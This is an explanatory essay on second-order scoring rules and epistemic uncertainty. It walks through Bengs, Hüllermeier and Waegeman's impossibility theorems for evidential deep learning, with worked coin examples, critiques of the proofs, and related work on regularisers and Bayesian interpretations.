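# Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman on second-order scoring rules for epistemic uncertainty

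## What a second-order prediction is and what a proper scoring rule does

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether any loss function rewards a model for faithfully representing its uncertainty about its own probabilities. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, they concluded that none seems to, and proved this for a large class of losses that includes those proposed in earlier papers.

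A loss function is a formula that turns a prediction and the actual outcome into a penalty, and training a model means adjusting it to lower the average penalty. Loss functions that encourage honest probabilities have existed since 1950, but the uncertainty about those probabilities is a separate quantity. A network that reads medical scans may output a 50% chance of disease because half of the patients with such a scan turn out to be ill, or because its training data contained nothing like that scan. A doctor would want to order another test in the second case but might gain nothing from one in the first.

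### Two coins

A forecaster has tossed one coin many thousands of times and knows that it is fair. A second coin is visibly bent, nobody has tossed it, and the forecaster has no idea which side the bend favours or by how much. The forecaster gives heads a probability of 50% on the next toss of each coin.

With the fair coin, all of the uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness in the outcome and remains even though the forecaster knows the true probabilities. The bent coin has aleatoric uncertainty too, but it also has epistemic uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge about the true probabilities. Tossing the bent coin a few hundred times would remove most of the epistemic part. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) give a purely epistemic example, the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or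 tail. A person may be evenly split between the two answers, as with a coin, but a dictionary would settle the question.

If the forecaster makes a single bet on the next toss, only the 50% matters. The difference between the coins matters when the forecaster can wait, abstain or gather data. If each coin comes up heads once, the forecast for the fair coin stays at 1/2, but the forecast for the bent coin rises to 2/3 if every possible bias seemed equally likely beforehand.

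Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic also depends on which measurements the model is given. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two classes of data points that overlap when the model is given one measurement but separate cleanly when it is given a second. Adding the second measurement removes the apparent randomness, which lowers aleatoric uncertainty, but the richer model needs more data to fit, which raises epistemic uncertainty.

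A first-order distribution, written p, is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as "heads 50%, tails 50%". This p is the same for the fair coin and the bent coin, so it doesn't distinguish them. A second-order distribution, written Q, is a probability distribution over first-order distributions. For the fair coin, Q is a point mass with all its probability on p = 1/2, which represents no epistemic uncertainty. For the bent coin, Q is spread evenly over every chance of heads from 0 to 1. The mean prediction, which is the average of p under Q, is 1/2 for both coins, and only the spread of Q around that mean differs.

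### Beta and Dirichlet distributions

For two outcomes, the second-order distribution is usually a Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has density proportional to θ^(a−1) · (1−θ)^(b−1), where θ is the chance of heads. Its mean prediction is m = a/(a+b) and its variance is m(1−m)/(a+b+1). Beta(1, 1) is flat and describes uncertainty about the bent coin's chance of heads before anyone has tossed it.

*Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021), a survey of models that output such distributions, explains that Bayesian updating adds the number of observed heads to a and the number of observed tails to b. Six heads and two tails therefore turn Beta(1, 1) into Beta(7, 3). The total, a + b = 10, can be read as a count of ten observations, of which eight are real tosses and two are imagined ones contributed by the flat starting distribution. Beta(700, 300) has the same mean as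 Beta(7, 3), so it gives the same 0.7 probability of heads on the next toss, but it represents much more evidence and its standard deviation is about 0.014 rather than 0.14.

The Dirichlet distribution extends this to K classes. It has one parameter α_k per class, and the mean prediction for class k is α_k/S, where S is the sum of all the parameters. When every parameter equals 1, the Dirichlet is uniform, which represents knowing nothing. Many papers therefore call α_k − 1 the evidence for class k. If there are ten classes, with 40 units of evidence for the first and none for the others, S is 50 and the mean prediction for the first class is 41/50, or 82%. A common summary of epistemic uncertainty is the ratio K/S, called vacuity, which is 0.2 in this example and 1 when there is no evidence.

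Researchers disagree about how best to summarise a second-order distribution as one number. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, criticise a popular measure, mutual information, partly because it is not highest when Q is uniform. It is about 0.28 bits for the bent coin with its flat Q, but 1 bit for a coin that is certain to be either double-headed or double-tailed. The 2023 paper is about whether a forecaster has reason to report the whole of Q truthfully, so its question does not depend on which measure is used.

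### Proper scoring of ordinary probabilities

Meteorologists faced the first-order version of the problem. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier was the first to look for a way of scoring probability forecasts that a dishonest forecaster could not game, and he proposed the squared loss in 1950. If r is the reported chance of rain, the loss is (r − y)², where y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not.

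Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 0.7. The forecaster does not know which loss will come, but can work out the expected loss, meaning the average over outcomes weighted by that belief:

0.7 · (1 − r)² + 0.3 · r² = (r − 0.7)² + 0.21

The first term on the right is zero when r = 0.7 and positive everywhere else. The average loss is 0.21 for a report of 0.7, 0.25 for a report of 0.9 or 0.5, and 0.30 for claiming certainty with r = 1. The 0.21 that remains at r = 0.7 is the variance of the outcome, 0.7 × 0.3. This is the aleatoric part of the loss, and no report can remove it.

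Replacing the squared error with the absolute error |r − y| makes the scoring rule improper. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% then has an expected loss of 0.7 − 0.4r, which is lowest at r = 1, so they would do best by announcing that rain is certain.

The general definitions follow the same pattern. Write L₁(r, y) for a first-order loss, and S₁(r, p) for the expected loss of reporting r when the outcome follows p. The loss is proper if S₁(r, p) ≥ S₁(p, p) for every r and p, so that no report has a lower expected loss than the honest one. It is strictly proper if the inequality is strict whenever r differs from p, so that every dishonest report costs more. (The 2023 paper reserves the term "scoring rule" for the expected loss S₁, while most of the literature gives that name to L₁.)

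Strictness matters because under a loss that is proper but not strictly proper, other reports can do as well as the honest one. Consider a loss of 1 for a forecast on the wrong side of 50% and 0 otherwise. A forecaster with a 70% belief loses 0.3 on average by reporting 0.7 and cannot do better, so the loss is proper. But reporting 0.51 or 0.99 does equally well, so the report only tells us that the forecaster thinks the event is more likely than not. The squared loss and the logarithmic loss are both strictly proper. The logarithmic loss is −log of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. Machine-learning researchers know it as cross-entropy and use it to train most classifiers.

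Strict properness also lets ordinary training recover probabilities from data that contain only outcomes. A training set for rain, for example, consists of days labelled 1 or 0. If 700 out of 1,000 similar days were wet, the average squared loss of a constant report r over those days is (r − 0.7)² + 0.21. The frequency of wet days takes the place of the forecaster's belief, and minimising the average loss gives r = 0.7.

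Real inputs complicate this because a model rarely sees the same scan or weather map twice, and a single label is not enough to determine a probability. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) note that the usual solution is to assume that nearby inputs have similar probabilities. A decision tree does this explicitly by dividing the inputs into regions and treating the training labels in each region as tosses of the same coin. Neural networks rely on a looser form of the same assumption.

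Waghmare and Ziegel present a theorem that a loss is strictly proper if and only if, for every relation between inputs and outcomes, the true conditional probabilities uniquely minimise its expected value. With enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising such a loss therefore recovers those probabilities. Anyone who wants to learn probabilities reliably by minimising a loss on single labels needs a strictly proper one.

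### The same idea one level up

Evidential deep learning is an attempt to repeat this success for second-order distributions. Instead of one probability per class, an evidential classifier outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, and a second-order loss L₂(Q, y) compares that distribution with the one observed label. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) started this line of work for classification. It changed very little in the network itself. The last layer outputs a non-negative amount of evidence for each class, and adding 1 to each amount gives the Dirichlet parameters.

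Bengs and colleagues write the classification losses in this literature in a common form:

L₂(Q, y) = (average of L₁(p, y) over p drawn from Q) + λ · KL(Q, uniform)

L₁ is a first-order loss such as the squared loss. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when the two are the same. The number λ ≥ 0 is the weight on the second term, the regulariser.

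The first term is meant to make the prediction accurate. With the squared loss on a coin, it equals (m − y)² plus the variance of Q, where m is the mean prediction. Minimising the squared error moves m towards the correct probability, as in ordinary training. The variance penalises a wide Q whichever way the coin lands, adding about 0.019 more to the loss for Beta(7, 3) than for Beta(700, 300). The regulariser counteracts this by penalising Q for moving away from the uniform distribution. The divergence from uniform is about 2.8 for Beta(700, 300) and 0.6 for Beta(7, 3). For the same outcome, the total loss is therefore lower for Beta(7, 3) when λ is above roughly 0.0085, and lower for Beta(700, 300) when λ is below that.

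Sensoy and colleagues used a narrower version of the regulariser that penalises only evidence for the wrong classes. They reset the parameter of the correct class to 1 before computing the divergence. The ten-class prediction with 40 units of evidence for the first class therefore incurs no penalty if that class is correct, and is penalised for all 40 units if it is not. Sensoy and colleagues added the penalty because a network picks up misleading patterns. A large circle in an image of a handwritten digit is evidence for a zero, but some sixes have one too, and if those sixes are rare in the training data, the first term alone may not remove the false evidence. They wanted the total evidence to shrink towards zero for any image that the network could not classify correctly. They also raised λ gradually from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data, so that the network would not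 settle on assigning no evidence to any class before it had learned anything.

*Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2019) is the starting point for regression, where the outcome is a number such as a house price or the distance to an object in a photograph. The first-order distribution is a bell curve with an unknown mean and variance. The second-order distribution, over the mean and variance, is a normal-inverse-gamma, whose four parameters, γ, ν, α and β, the network outputs. The prediction is γ. The aleatoric uncertainty is the expected variance of the bell curve, β/(α − 1), and the epistemic uncertainty is this divided by ν, which can be read as a count of imagined observations.

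The loss again has two terms. The first is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the model, averaged over Q, assigns to the observed value. The second is the size of the prediction error multiplied by the total evidence, |y − γ| · (2ν + α), so large evidence adds a lot to the loss when the prediction misses and little when it is close. Amini and colleagues used this term because the natural choice, a divergence from a state of zero evidence, is undefined for this family. They reported that setting the second term's weight, λ, to 0 gives overconfident estimates and that too large a λ inflates the uncertainty.

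Much of the appeal of evidential models is that they need less computation than the main alternatives, which estimate epistemic uncertainty from many predictions. An ensemble trains several networks, typically five to ten according to Wimmer and colleagues, and measures how much they disagree. A Bayesian neural network places a prior distribution over its weights and then has to sample from the posterior, which is the prior updated on the data. It is also far from obvious what a sensible prior over millions of weights looks like. An evidential model needs one network, one forward pass and no explicit prior over the weights. On a small housing-price benchmark, Amini and colleagues measured 0.85 milliseconds for an evidential model's prediction and 3.35 for an ensemble of five.

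These advantages have kept the method in use. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still lists the need for only a single pass as an attraction, and the software library that *probly* (2026) describes includes an evidential classifier with the squared loss and the KL regulariser. The regulariser's weight controls the trade-off between a narrow Q and a wide one. Its final value is 1.0 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and 0.01 for the much larger ImageNet.

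## Why no loss on single outcomes rewards an honest second-order prediction

To find out whether any second-order loss rewards honesty, Bengs and colleagues carried the definition of a proper loss up one level. Write Q for the second-order distribution that the forecaster believes and Q̂ for the one that the forecaster reports. The expected loss of the report is

S₂(Q̂, Q) = the average, over p drawn from Q, of the average of L₂(Q̂, y) over outcomes y drawn from p

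With the bent coin, this means drawing a bias from Q, tossing a coin with that bias, computing the loss for the result, and averaging over many repetitions. As in the first-order case, the loss is proper if S₂(Q̂, Q) is never smaller than S₂(Q, Q), and strictly proper if S₂(Q̂, Q) is larger whenever Q̂ differs from Q.

Q is a belief, and nothing in the world corresponds to it the way the frequency of wet days corresponds to a 70% chance of rain. The bent coin has only one bias. Bengs and colleagues acknowledge that there is no true second-order distribution, so they ask only whether a forecaster who wants a low loss has a reason to report Q honestly.

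### The 2023 theorems

Bengs and colleagues begin by working out the shape that a proper second-order loss must have. This is easiest to see with the squared loss for a rain forecast. A forecaster who believes the probability of rain is p and reports p expects to lose p(1 − p), which forms an arch as p goes from 0 to 1. A forecaster who reports 0.7 whatever they believe expects to lose 0.49 − 0.4p, which is a straight line. The line touches the arch at p = 0.7, where both equal 0.21, and lies above it everywhere else. At p = 0.5, for example, the line is at 0.29 and the arch is at 0.25.

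Every proper loss consists of an arch like this (a concave function) and, for each report, a line that touches the arch at that report. The loss is strictly proper only if the arch has no straight stretches, because a line could touch a straight stretch at several beliefs. Theorem 4.4 of the paper extends this characterisation to second-order losses, with Q in place of p.

Theorem 5.1, the main result for classification, states that a loss is not proper if it meets either of two conditions. One condition is that the loss is almost continuous and ranks reports by their mean predictions alone. When class y occurs, one report gets a lower loss than another if and only if its mean prediction gave y a higher probability.

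The other condition concerns losses that sometimes reverse this ranking. There must be two reports, Q and Q̄, such that Q̄ has the lower loss when y occurs even though its mean prediction gave y the lower probability. The condition also limits how much worse Q̄ may do on the other classes. The loss when another class occurs minus the loss when y occurs, summed over all the other classes, must be no larger for Q̄ than for Q. Bengs and colleagues regard this as a mild requirement that the loss treat errors on different classes alike, but they acknowledge that some losses meet neither condition.

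Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman relate the conditions to the weight λ on the regulariser. They see a loss that reverses the ranking as a generalisation of a loss with too large a λ, which draws the model towards flat second-order distributions. They see a loss that ranks by the mean as a generalisation of a loss with too small a λ, which draws the model towards peaked distributions. Their 2022 paper had found both problems in the particular losses then in use.

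Theorem 5.2 does the same for regression. It rules out any almost continuous loss that ranks reports only by the distance between the mean prediction and the observed number. It also rules out any loss under which some report Q̄ beats a point mass on a first-order distribution p̃, both at almost every outcome near the mean of p̃ and on average over the outcomes further away. Under such a loss, a forecaster who is certain that p̃ is correct would do better by reporting Q̄ than by honestly reporting the point mass.

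Proposition 5.3 applies this to Amini and colleagues' loss for deep evidential regression, which penalizes evidence when the prediction is wrong. A forecaster who is certain of p̃ has infinite evidence, so an honest report incurs an infinite penalty unless the outcome exactly matches the prediction, while a report with one unit of evidence incurs a finite one. The argument holds only for λ > 0, because at λ = 0 only the logarithmic loss of the averaged prediction remains, and no report has a lower expected loss than the honest one.

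Bengs and colleagues think the most likely explanation for these results is a mismatch of levels. The loss compares a second-order prediction directly with an outcome, which they call a zero-order observation, and skips the first-order level in between. To score Q̂ properly, one would need to observe a sample of probabilities drawn from Q. They say such data cannot exist even in principle, because the true probability for a given input is a constant. They concede that their theorems "do not completely exclude existence" of a suitable loss, but conclude that second-order learning must be Bayesian, with a prior that influences the reported epistemic uncertainty.

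### Beliefs with the same mean

A shorter argument than the ones in the paper removes the remaining doubt about existence. The forecaster pays L₂(Q̂, y) when y occurs, so all that matters for the expected loss is how probable each y is. Under the belief Q, the probability of y is the average of p(y) over Q, which is the mean prediction. Writing m_Q for the mean prediction,

S₂(Q̂, Q) = Σ over y of m_Q(y) · L₂(Q̂, y)

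The spread of Q has dropped out. (For regression, an integral replaces the sum and nothing else changes.)

Two different beliefs, Q and Q′, can have the same mean prediction. Any given report then has the same expected loss under both. If the loss were strictly proper, a forecaster who believes Q would expect a lower loss from reporting Q than from reporting Q′, and a forecaster who believes Q′ would expect the opposite. This contradicts the equality of expected losses, so no second-order loss on a single outcome is strictly proper over all second-order distributions, whether or not it is continuous and however it treats the classes.

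If the loss is proper but not strictly proper, both reports have the same expected loss, as does every other report with the correct mean prediction.

Three people each give heads a probability of 1/2. One knows that the coin is fair. Another has no idea of its bias and holds a uniform distribution over it. The third knows that the coin is equally likely to be two-headed or two-tailed. Each can report any of the three beliefs. The table gives the expected loss of each report under three losses, and the numbers are the same for all three people.

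| Report | Squared loss averaged over Q̂ | The same plus λ · KL(Q̂, uniform), for any λ > 0 | Squared loss of the mean prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly fair | 0.25 | infinite | 0.25 |
| Uniform over all biases | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Two-headed or two-tailed | 0.50 | infinite | 0.25 |

Without a regulariser, all three people do best by claiming to know that the coin is fair. With a regulariser, the best of the three reports is the uniform distribution, even for the person who knows that the coin is fair. If they can report any distribution, the best choice has a density proportional to exp(−(θ − 1/2)²/λ), where θ is the chance of heads. For λ = 0.02, this is a bell curve around 1/2 with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The width depends on λ, not on what any of the three people knows about the coin. The squared loss of the mean prediction is proper, but it gives nobody a reason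 to prefer one of the three reports to another.

The argument also fits the paper's characterisation of proper losses by a concave function. Any mixture of "certainly fair" and "two-headed or two-tailed" has a mean prediction of 1/2, so for a proper loss this function is constant between the two beliefs. A strictly proper loss requires a strictly concave function, which cannot be constant between two different beliefs.

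A large training set does not get around this, because ordinary training scores each outcome separately and averages the results. Suppose a coin lands heads 7 times in 10 tosses. The average loss of a constant report Q̂ is 0.7 · L₂(Q̂, heads) + 0.3 · L₂(Q̂, tails). After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses the formula is the same, so for a fixed loss the best report is the same too. A Bayesian who started from the uniform distribution would hold Beta(8, 4) in the first case and Beta(701, 301) in the second. Minimizing the average loss cannot reproduce this difference, because the average depends only on the proportion of heads and not on the number of tosses.

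Bengs and colleagues mention that Whitcomb and Benson pointed out a similar issue in 1996 for the continuous ranked probability score, a loss that compares a forecast distribution for a number with the number that occurs. Whitcomb and Benson did not study the general question of whether any loss on single outcomes rewards an honest second-order prediction.

*Elicitation for Aggregation* (Frongillo, Chen and Kash, 2014) contains an argument closer to the one above. In its example, Alice asks two people for the chance of rain. Bob has spent the day studying radar images and says 80%. Carol has glanced out of the window and says 10%. Alice wants to give Bob more weight, so she needs to know how much evidence lies behind each number, and she can pay them according to whether it rains. Frongillo and colleagues prove that anything she learns from a person who maximises their expected payment is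 a function of that person's probability for the observed outcome. The proof is short, because the person chooses a report by comparing expected payments, which depend only on that probability.

The same lemma limits what Alice can gain by scoring against a simulated probability. She could use the observed outcome to update her beliefs about the underlying chance of rain, draw a random value from the updated distribution, and score the reported second-order distribution against that value. This would give her a probability to score against, which Bengs and colleagues say is missing, but the simulated value contains no information about the weather beyond the observed outcome. Frongillo and colleagues show that the method works only where she could have computed the second-order distribution from the ordinary forecast anyway.

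Chambers and Lambert (2018), in *Dynamic Belief Elicitation*, find the same limit when people learn something before they see the outcome. Suppose two people are about to take a test, and each puts the chance of passing at 0.5. One expects to be no surer of the result after taking it, while the other expects to know for certain. Scoring their initial forecasts against the result reveals only the 0.5, not how much each expects to learn.

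But a choice of payments can separate the two people. Chambers and Lambert offer either $6 for certain or the right to bet on passing or failing after the test but before the grade, with $10 for a correct bet. The person who expects to learn nothing values the bet at $5 and takes the $6. The person who expects to know values it at $10 and waits. The payment still depends on a single grade, but it also depends on a second decision that the person makes after learning more, whereas S₂ allows only one report.

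The mean prediction is sufficient for an immediate decision, as it was for a single bet on the two coins. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives this as one reason for evaluating only first-order predictions. Another reason is that there is still no broadly accepted way to evaluate second-order predictions.

### Where the theorems go too far

The same-mean argument rules out strictly proper losses. Theorems 5.1 and 5.2 are meant to rule out all proper losses, but in three of their four cases that claim is too strong as stated.

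With two classes, the squared loss of the mean prediction is (m − y)², where m is the mean probability of heads and y is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. When heads comes up, a higher m means a lower loss, and when tails comes up, a lower m does. The loss is continuous and ranks reports by the mean alone, so Theorem 5.1 implies that it is improper. But it is simply the ordinary squared loss applied to the mean prediction, and it is proper. (The logarithmic loss of the mean prediction is a counterexample with any number of classes, provided that the loss may be infinite when an outcome occurs that the forecaster had called impossible.)

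The gap is in one step of the proof. Bengs and colleagues compare the honest report with a report that tails is certain, and look for a belief under which the dishonest report has the lower expected loss. They need the belief's mean probability of heads, m, to be positive but below a threshold, and they argue that continuity allows this. But the threshold also depends on the belief. For the squared loss it is m/2, so no positive m can be below it.

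The regression version has the same problem. The squared error of the mean prediction ranks reports by their distance from the outcome, as Theorem 5.2 requires. For beliefs with a finite variance, its expected value is that variance plus the squared difference between the reported and believed means, so an honest report never has a higher expected loss than any other. Waghmare and Ziegel give this loss as a standard example of a proper loss that is not strictly proper. The proof requires the weight λ* on one of two first-order distributions to fall below a threshold, which for the squared error is λ*/2.

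The case of Theorem 5.1 in which the loss reverses the ranking is sound for two classes. The inequalities together imply that Q̄ has a lower loss than Q whichever class occurs, so anyone who believes Q should report Q̄, and the loss can't be proper.

For example, under the regularised squared loss from the evidential literature with λ = 1, Beta(7, 3) has a lower loss than Beta(701, 299) whichever way the coin lands. Somebody who has watched a thousand tosses would therefore get a lower loss by reporting as if they had seen only ten. At λ = 0 the loss favours peaked reports instead, and a point mass at 0.7 has a lower loss on both outcomes than a much wider Beta distribution with a slightly higher mean. So this condition covers losses that favour peaked reports as well as those that favour flat ones.

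With three classes the theorem fails here too. The Brier loss, which extends the squared loss to several classes, adds up the squared errors of all the class probabilities. Apply it to the mean prediction and compare two reports:

- Q has the mean prediction (0.40, 0.60, 0).
- Q̄ has the mean prediction (0.39, 0.305, 0.305).

If class 1 occurs, Q̄ has the lower loss, about 0.56 against 0.72, although it assigns class 1 slightly less probability. Q's loss is higher because it puts 0.60 on a single wrong class. The inequality on the other classes also holds, with a total of 0.34 for Q̄ and 0.40 for Q. Theorem 5.1 therefore implies that the loss is improper, but a forecaster who believes Q expects a loss of 0.48 from reporting Q and 0.66 from reporting Q̄. The expected loss weights each class by its probability, while the inequality adds the classes up without weights, and the proof doesn't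 account for this difference. The difference doesn't matter when there is only one other class.

The argument for the remaining case, in which some report beats a point mass in regression, is correct but nearly circular. If Q̄ does better than the point mass both near the mean of p̃ and on average elsewhere, then it does better overall, which already violates properness.

These errors barely affect the paper's main conclusion. The losses wrongly classified as improper in the theorems depend only on the mean prediction, so they can't reward an honest spread. For the evidential losses with a KL regulariser, the same-mean argument gives a simpler proof of impropriety that works for any number of classes and any λ. The expected loss differs between reports with the same mean prediction but different spreads, whereas a proper loss would have to give those reports the same expected loss whenever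 the mean is correct.

### When the mean prediction determines the spread

The impossibility result holds when the forecaster may hold any second-order belief. If the possible beliefs come from a narrower family, the mean prediction sometimes determines the rest of the belief. Frongillo and colleagues prove that an aggregator using one observed outcome can combine forecasts as well as someone who has seen all the evidence if and only if the ordinary forecast determines everything about the forecaster's evidence that matters for combining it.

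Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a measurement with a known error variance of 1. Someone starts with a normal prior, also of variance 1, for the true value. After n measurements, their variance for the true value is 1/(n + 1), so their forecast for the next measurement has variance 1 + 1/(n + 1). You can tell from a forecast variance of 1.1 that they have seen nine measurements. Within this family, the logarithmic loss of the mean prediction is strictly proper even for the second-order distribution, because the aleatoric variance is known in advance and the rest of the forecast variance must be epistemic.

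Evidential models have to learn aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty at once. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, found that many Dirichlet distributions give the same mean prediction in classification, as do many normal-inverse-gamma distributions in regression. With α = 3, for example, ν = 1 and β = 1 give an aleatoric variance of 0.5 and an epistemic variance of 0.5, while ν = 4 and β = 1.6 give 0.8 and 0.2. The forecast for the next observation is identical in both cases, so no outcome can favour one split over the other.

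Jürgens and colleagues found an exception for counts, such as the number of calls to a helpline in an hour. If the first-order distribution is Poisson with an unknown rate and the second-order distribution over that rate is Gamma, each Gamma distribution gives a different mean prediction.

But they warn that even here the trained model need not represent its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. Training finds the Gamma distribution whose mean prediction best fits the counts. If the calls in a given kind of hour follow one Poisson distribution, the expected loss is lowest when the Gamma distribution has no spread, however little data the model was trained on. A strictly proper loss rewards forecasters for reporting a belief they already hold, but training replaces that belief with the actual frequencies of the outcomes, which contain no information about the model's epistemic uncertainty.

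This supports Bengs and colleagues' view that information about the spread must come from something other than a loss on single outcomes, but it doesn't establish that the source must be a prior. Jürgens and colleagues, who include Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, use a frequentist standard instead. They imagine drawing many fresh training sets of the same size and fitting an ordinary first-order model to each. Under their standard, a second-order model should report the distribution of the resulting predictions.

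## Does the result count against evidential deep learning in practice?

Evidential models are often good at detecting inputs unlike their training data, and the 2023 theorems did not change that. But critics hold that the spread of the second-order distribution is an artefact of the loss function and has little connection to how much the model has learned. Defenders reply that many tasks only require ranking inputs from least to most uncertain, which a model can do correctly even if every spread is the wrong size. They also argue that the regulariser acts as a Bayesian prior, which Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman say second-order learning needs.

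### How the regulariser sets the spread

The averaged loss alone favours false certainty, as the fair coin example in the previous section showed. The regulariser prevents that, but the width of the optimal Q then depends on λ.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out the optimum for a wide class of evidential losses. The answer is simplest for the logarithmic loss. Suppose that a share η_k of the labels for some input belongs to class k. The average loss of Q is then

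(average of −Σ η_k · log p_k over p drawn from Q) + λ · KL(Q, uniform)

Apart from a constant, this equals λ times the KL divergence between Q and a target whose density is proportional to the product of p_k^(η_k/λ) over all k. The divergence is zero when Q equals the target and positive otherwise, so the optimum is the target, a Dirichlet distribution with parameters α_k = 1 + η_k/λ.

This formula does not include the number of training examples, and the total evidence is always 1/λ. For a fair coin, the optimum is Beta(6, 6) at λ = 0.1, with a standard deviation of about 0.14, and Beta(51, 51) at λ = 0.01, with a standard deviation of about 0.05.

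The weight λ also affects the mean prediction and the estimated aleatoric uncertainty. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time gives Beta(10, 2) at λ = 0.1, whose mean is only 0.83. For the fair coin, the estimated aleatoric uncertainty (the average entropy of p under Q) is 0.94 bits at λ = 0.1 and 0.99 bits at λ = 0.01, while the true value is 1 bit.

Several losses have this same optimum, although their inventors justified them in quite different ways. One is the loss of Belief Matching, an evidential classifier trained on the formula above. With the squared loss, the optimum is also independent of the sample size, though it is not a Dirichlet distribution.

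The formula gives the right answer in one case. If λ = 1/N, where N is the number of tosses, the optimum is the distribution a Bayesian would reach from a uniform prior. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) considered letting λ shrink as the data grow, but objected that the learner's uncertainty would then be controlled from outside. That doesn't seem a serious problem for a single coin, since anyone can count the tosses, but it becomes one when a model has many different inputs. A common kind of scan may have thousands of relevant training examples and a rare kind only five, yet a single λ assigns both the same total evidence.

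### Testing whether the spread reflects the amount of data

In 2022, Bengs and colleagues required that the prediction minimising a second-order loss become less uncertain on average as the sample grows, and that it converge to a point mass on the true probabilities with unlimited data. They proved that a convex loss without a regulariser fails, because the optimum is a point mass even after one observation. They also claimed that, for regularised losses, too large a regularisation weight λ prevents convergence and too small a λ again produces a point mass.

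Shen and colleagues found an error in both of the latter proofs. Bengs and colleagues had taken the differential entropy of a point mass to be 0, but it is minus infinity. A point mass therefore incurs an infinite penalty under any positive λ and cannot be the optimum, so the claim about small λ is false. The claim about large λ is true and extends to every positive λ, because none allows convergence to a point mass.

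The 2022 paper also includes a simulation, but it supports the paper's conclusion less well than Bengs and colleagues suggest. They simulated between 10 and 100,000 tosses of a fair coin and of a coin with a 5% chance of heads, and looked for the loss-minimising Q among mixtures of two Dirichlet distributions. They concluded that uncertainty does not decrease with the sample size. But for the fair coin at λ = 0.1, their average entropy falls from 7.4 bits after 10 tosses to 1.6 bits after 100,000, compared with about 10 bits for the uniform distribution.

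Their figures for λ ≥ 0.1 closely follow the entropy of a normal distribution with variance λ/(2N), particularly in the larger samples. That distribution is optimal when a single penalty applies to the whole sample. Evidential training applies the penalty to every example, so the optimum does not depend on N. The simulation therefore seems to have tested something closer to Bayesian updating than to the method the paper criticises.

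Shen and colleagues ran the more direct test. They trained evidential image classifiers on increasing amounts of data and measured epistemic uncertainty as the average mutual information on held-out images. Accuracy rose, but the measured uncertainty stayed almost constant, as their theorem predicts.

Jürgens and colleagues asked instead whether the spread has the right size at a given sample size. They compared it with what they call the reference distribution, which requires retraining an ordinary model on many fresh samples. They could do this because they generated the data themselves. Each training example had a single input between 0 and 0.5, and the chance of a positive label varied with that input between 50% and 90%. There was no training data between 0.5 and 1. They drew 100 training sets at each of three sizes (100, 500 and 1,000 examples) and fitted a small network to each set.

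Jürgens and colleagues then trained evidential networks of the same design to output a Beta distribution. With the loss averaged over Q and no regulariser, the distributions were close to point masses. A regulariser with λ = 0.01 widened them, but they still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no training data. They also measured the average distance from the reference for six values of λ between 0 and 0.5. This distance was relatively high both inside and outside the range of the training data, and changing λ by orders of magnitude made little difference.

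Jürgens and colleagues do not present the reference as the true epistemic uncertainty, because it depends on the network, the loss and the optimiser. A model that is too simple could make nearly the same wrong prediction after every retraining, and the reference would then be narrow. Still, evidential models are supposed to replace the computationally intensive training of many networks, so it is reasonable to check whether they reproduce its result.

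For regression, the main criticism comes from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2023). According to Shen and colleagues, that paper showed that the loss function used by Amini and colleagues has a degenerate optimum, which suggests that the method's empirical success is an accident of optimisation.

The two settings with identical forecasts from the previous section (ν = 1 and ν = 4, both with α = 3) help show why the optimum is degenerate. The regulariser multiplies the error by 2ν + α, which is 5 for ν = 1 and 11 for ν = 4. Setting ν = 0.1 and β = 0.18 gives the same forecast but reduces the multiplier to 3.2, with an epistemic part of 0.91 and an aleatoric part of 0.09. Reducing ν further lowers the loss further, so the loss is lowest when nearly all of the variance is classified as epistemic, even if it comes from noise that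 no amount of data would remove.

If a trained network outputs something more sensible, it is because training stopped before reaching the optimum. Jürgens and colleagues used this loss without a regulariser to train 40 classifiers on the same 1,000 examples, varying only the initial weights. The resulting Beta parameters differed widely from run to run. Adding a regulariser reduced the variation substantially.

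### The regulariser as a prior

In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) defend the method as a form of Bayesian inference. They start from a tempered update, in which each observation counts τ times instead of once, so one label of class k adds τ to the parameter α_k. They show that the evidential log loss measures how far the network's output is from this tempered posterior, with τ = 1/λ, and that replacing the log-likelihood with a squared error gives the loss of Sensoy and colleagues.

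They use this framework to explain several variants as choices about the prior or the update. MERIT, from 2025, sets the prior according to how common each class is in the training data. R-EDL, from 2023, makes the strength of the prior adjustable instead of fixing it at the number of classes. Liu and colleagues report that their own general version performs comparably to or better than existing evidential methods.

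The derivation is sound, and it gives the loss the Bayesian justification it was said to lack. But it does not make the spread mean what the spread of a Bayesian posterior would. At λ = 0.01, the update treats every label as 100 observations. Because each training example is compared separately with the same prior, the evidence never accumulates across examples. Training converges to the posterior for 100 tosses with the observed proportion of heads, however many tosses there really were. Bengs and colleagues had already pointed out in 2022 that the influence of such a prior does not fade with more data, because there is one prior per example rather than one for the whole data set.

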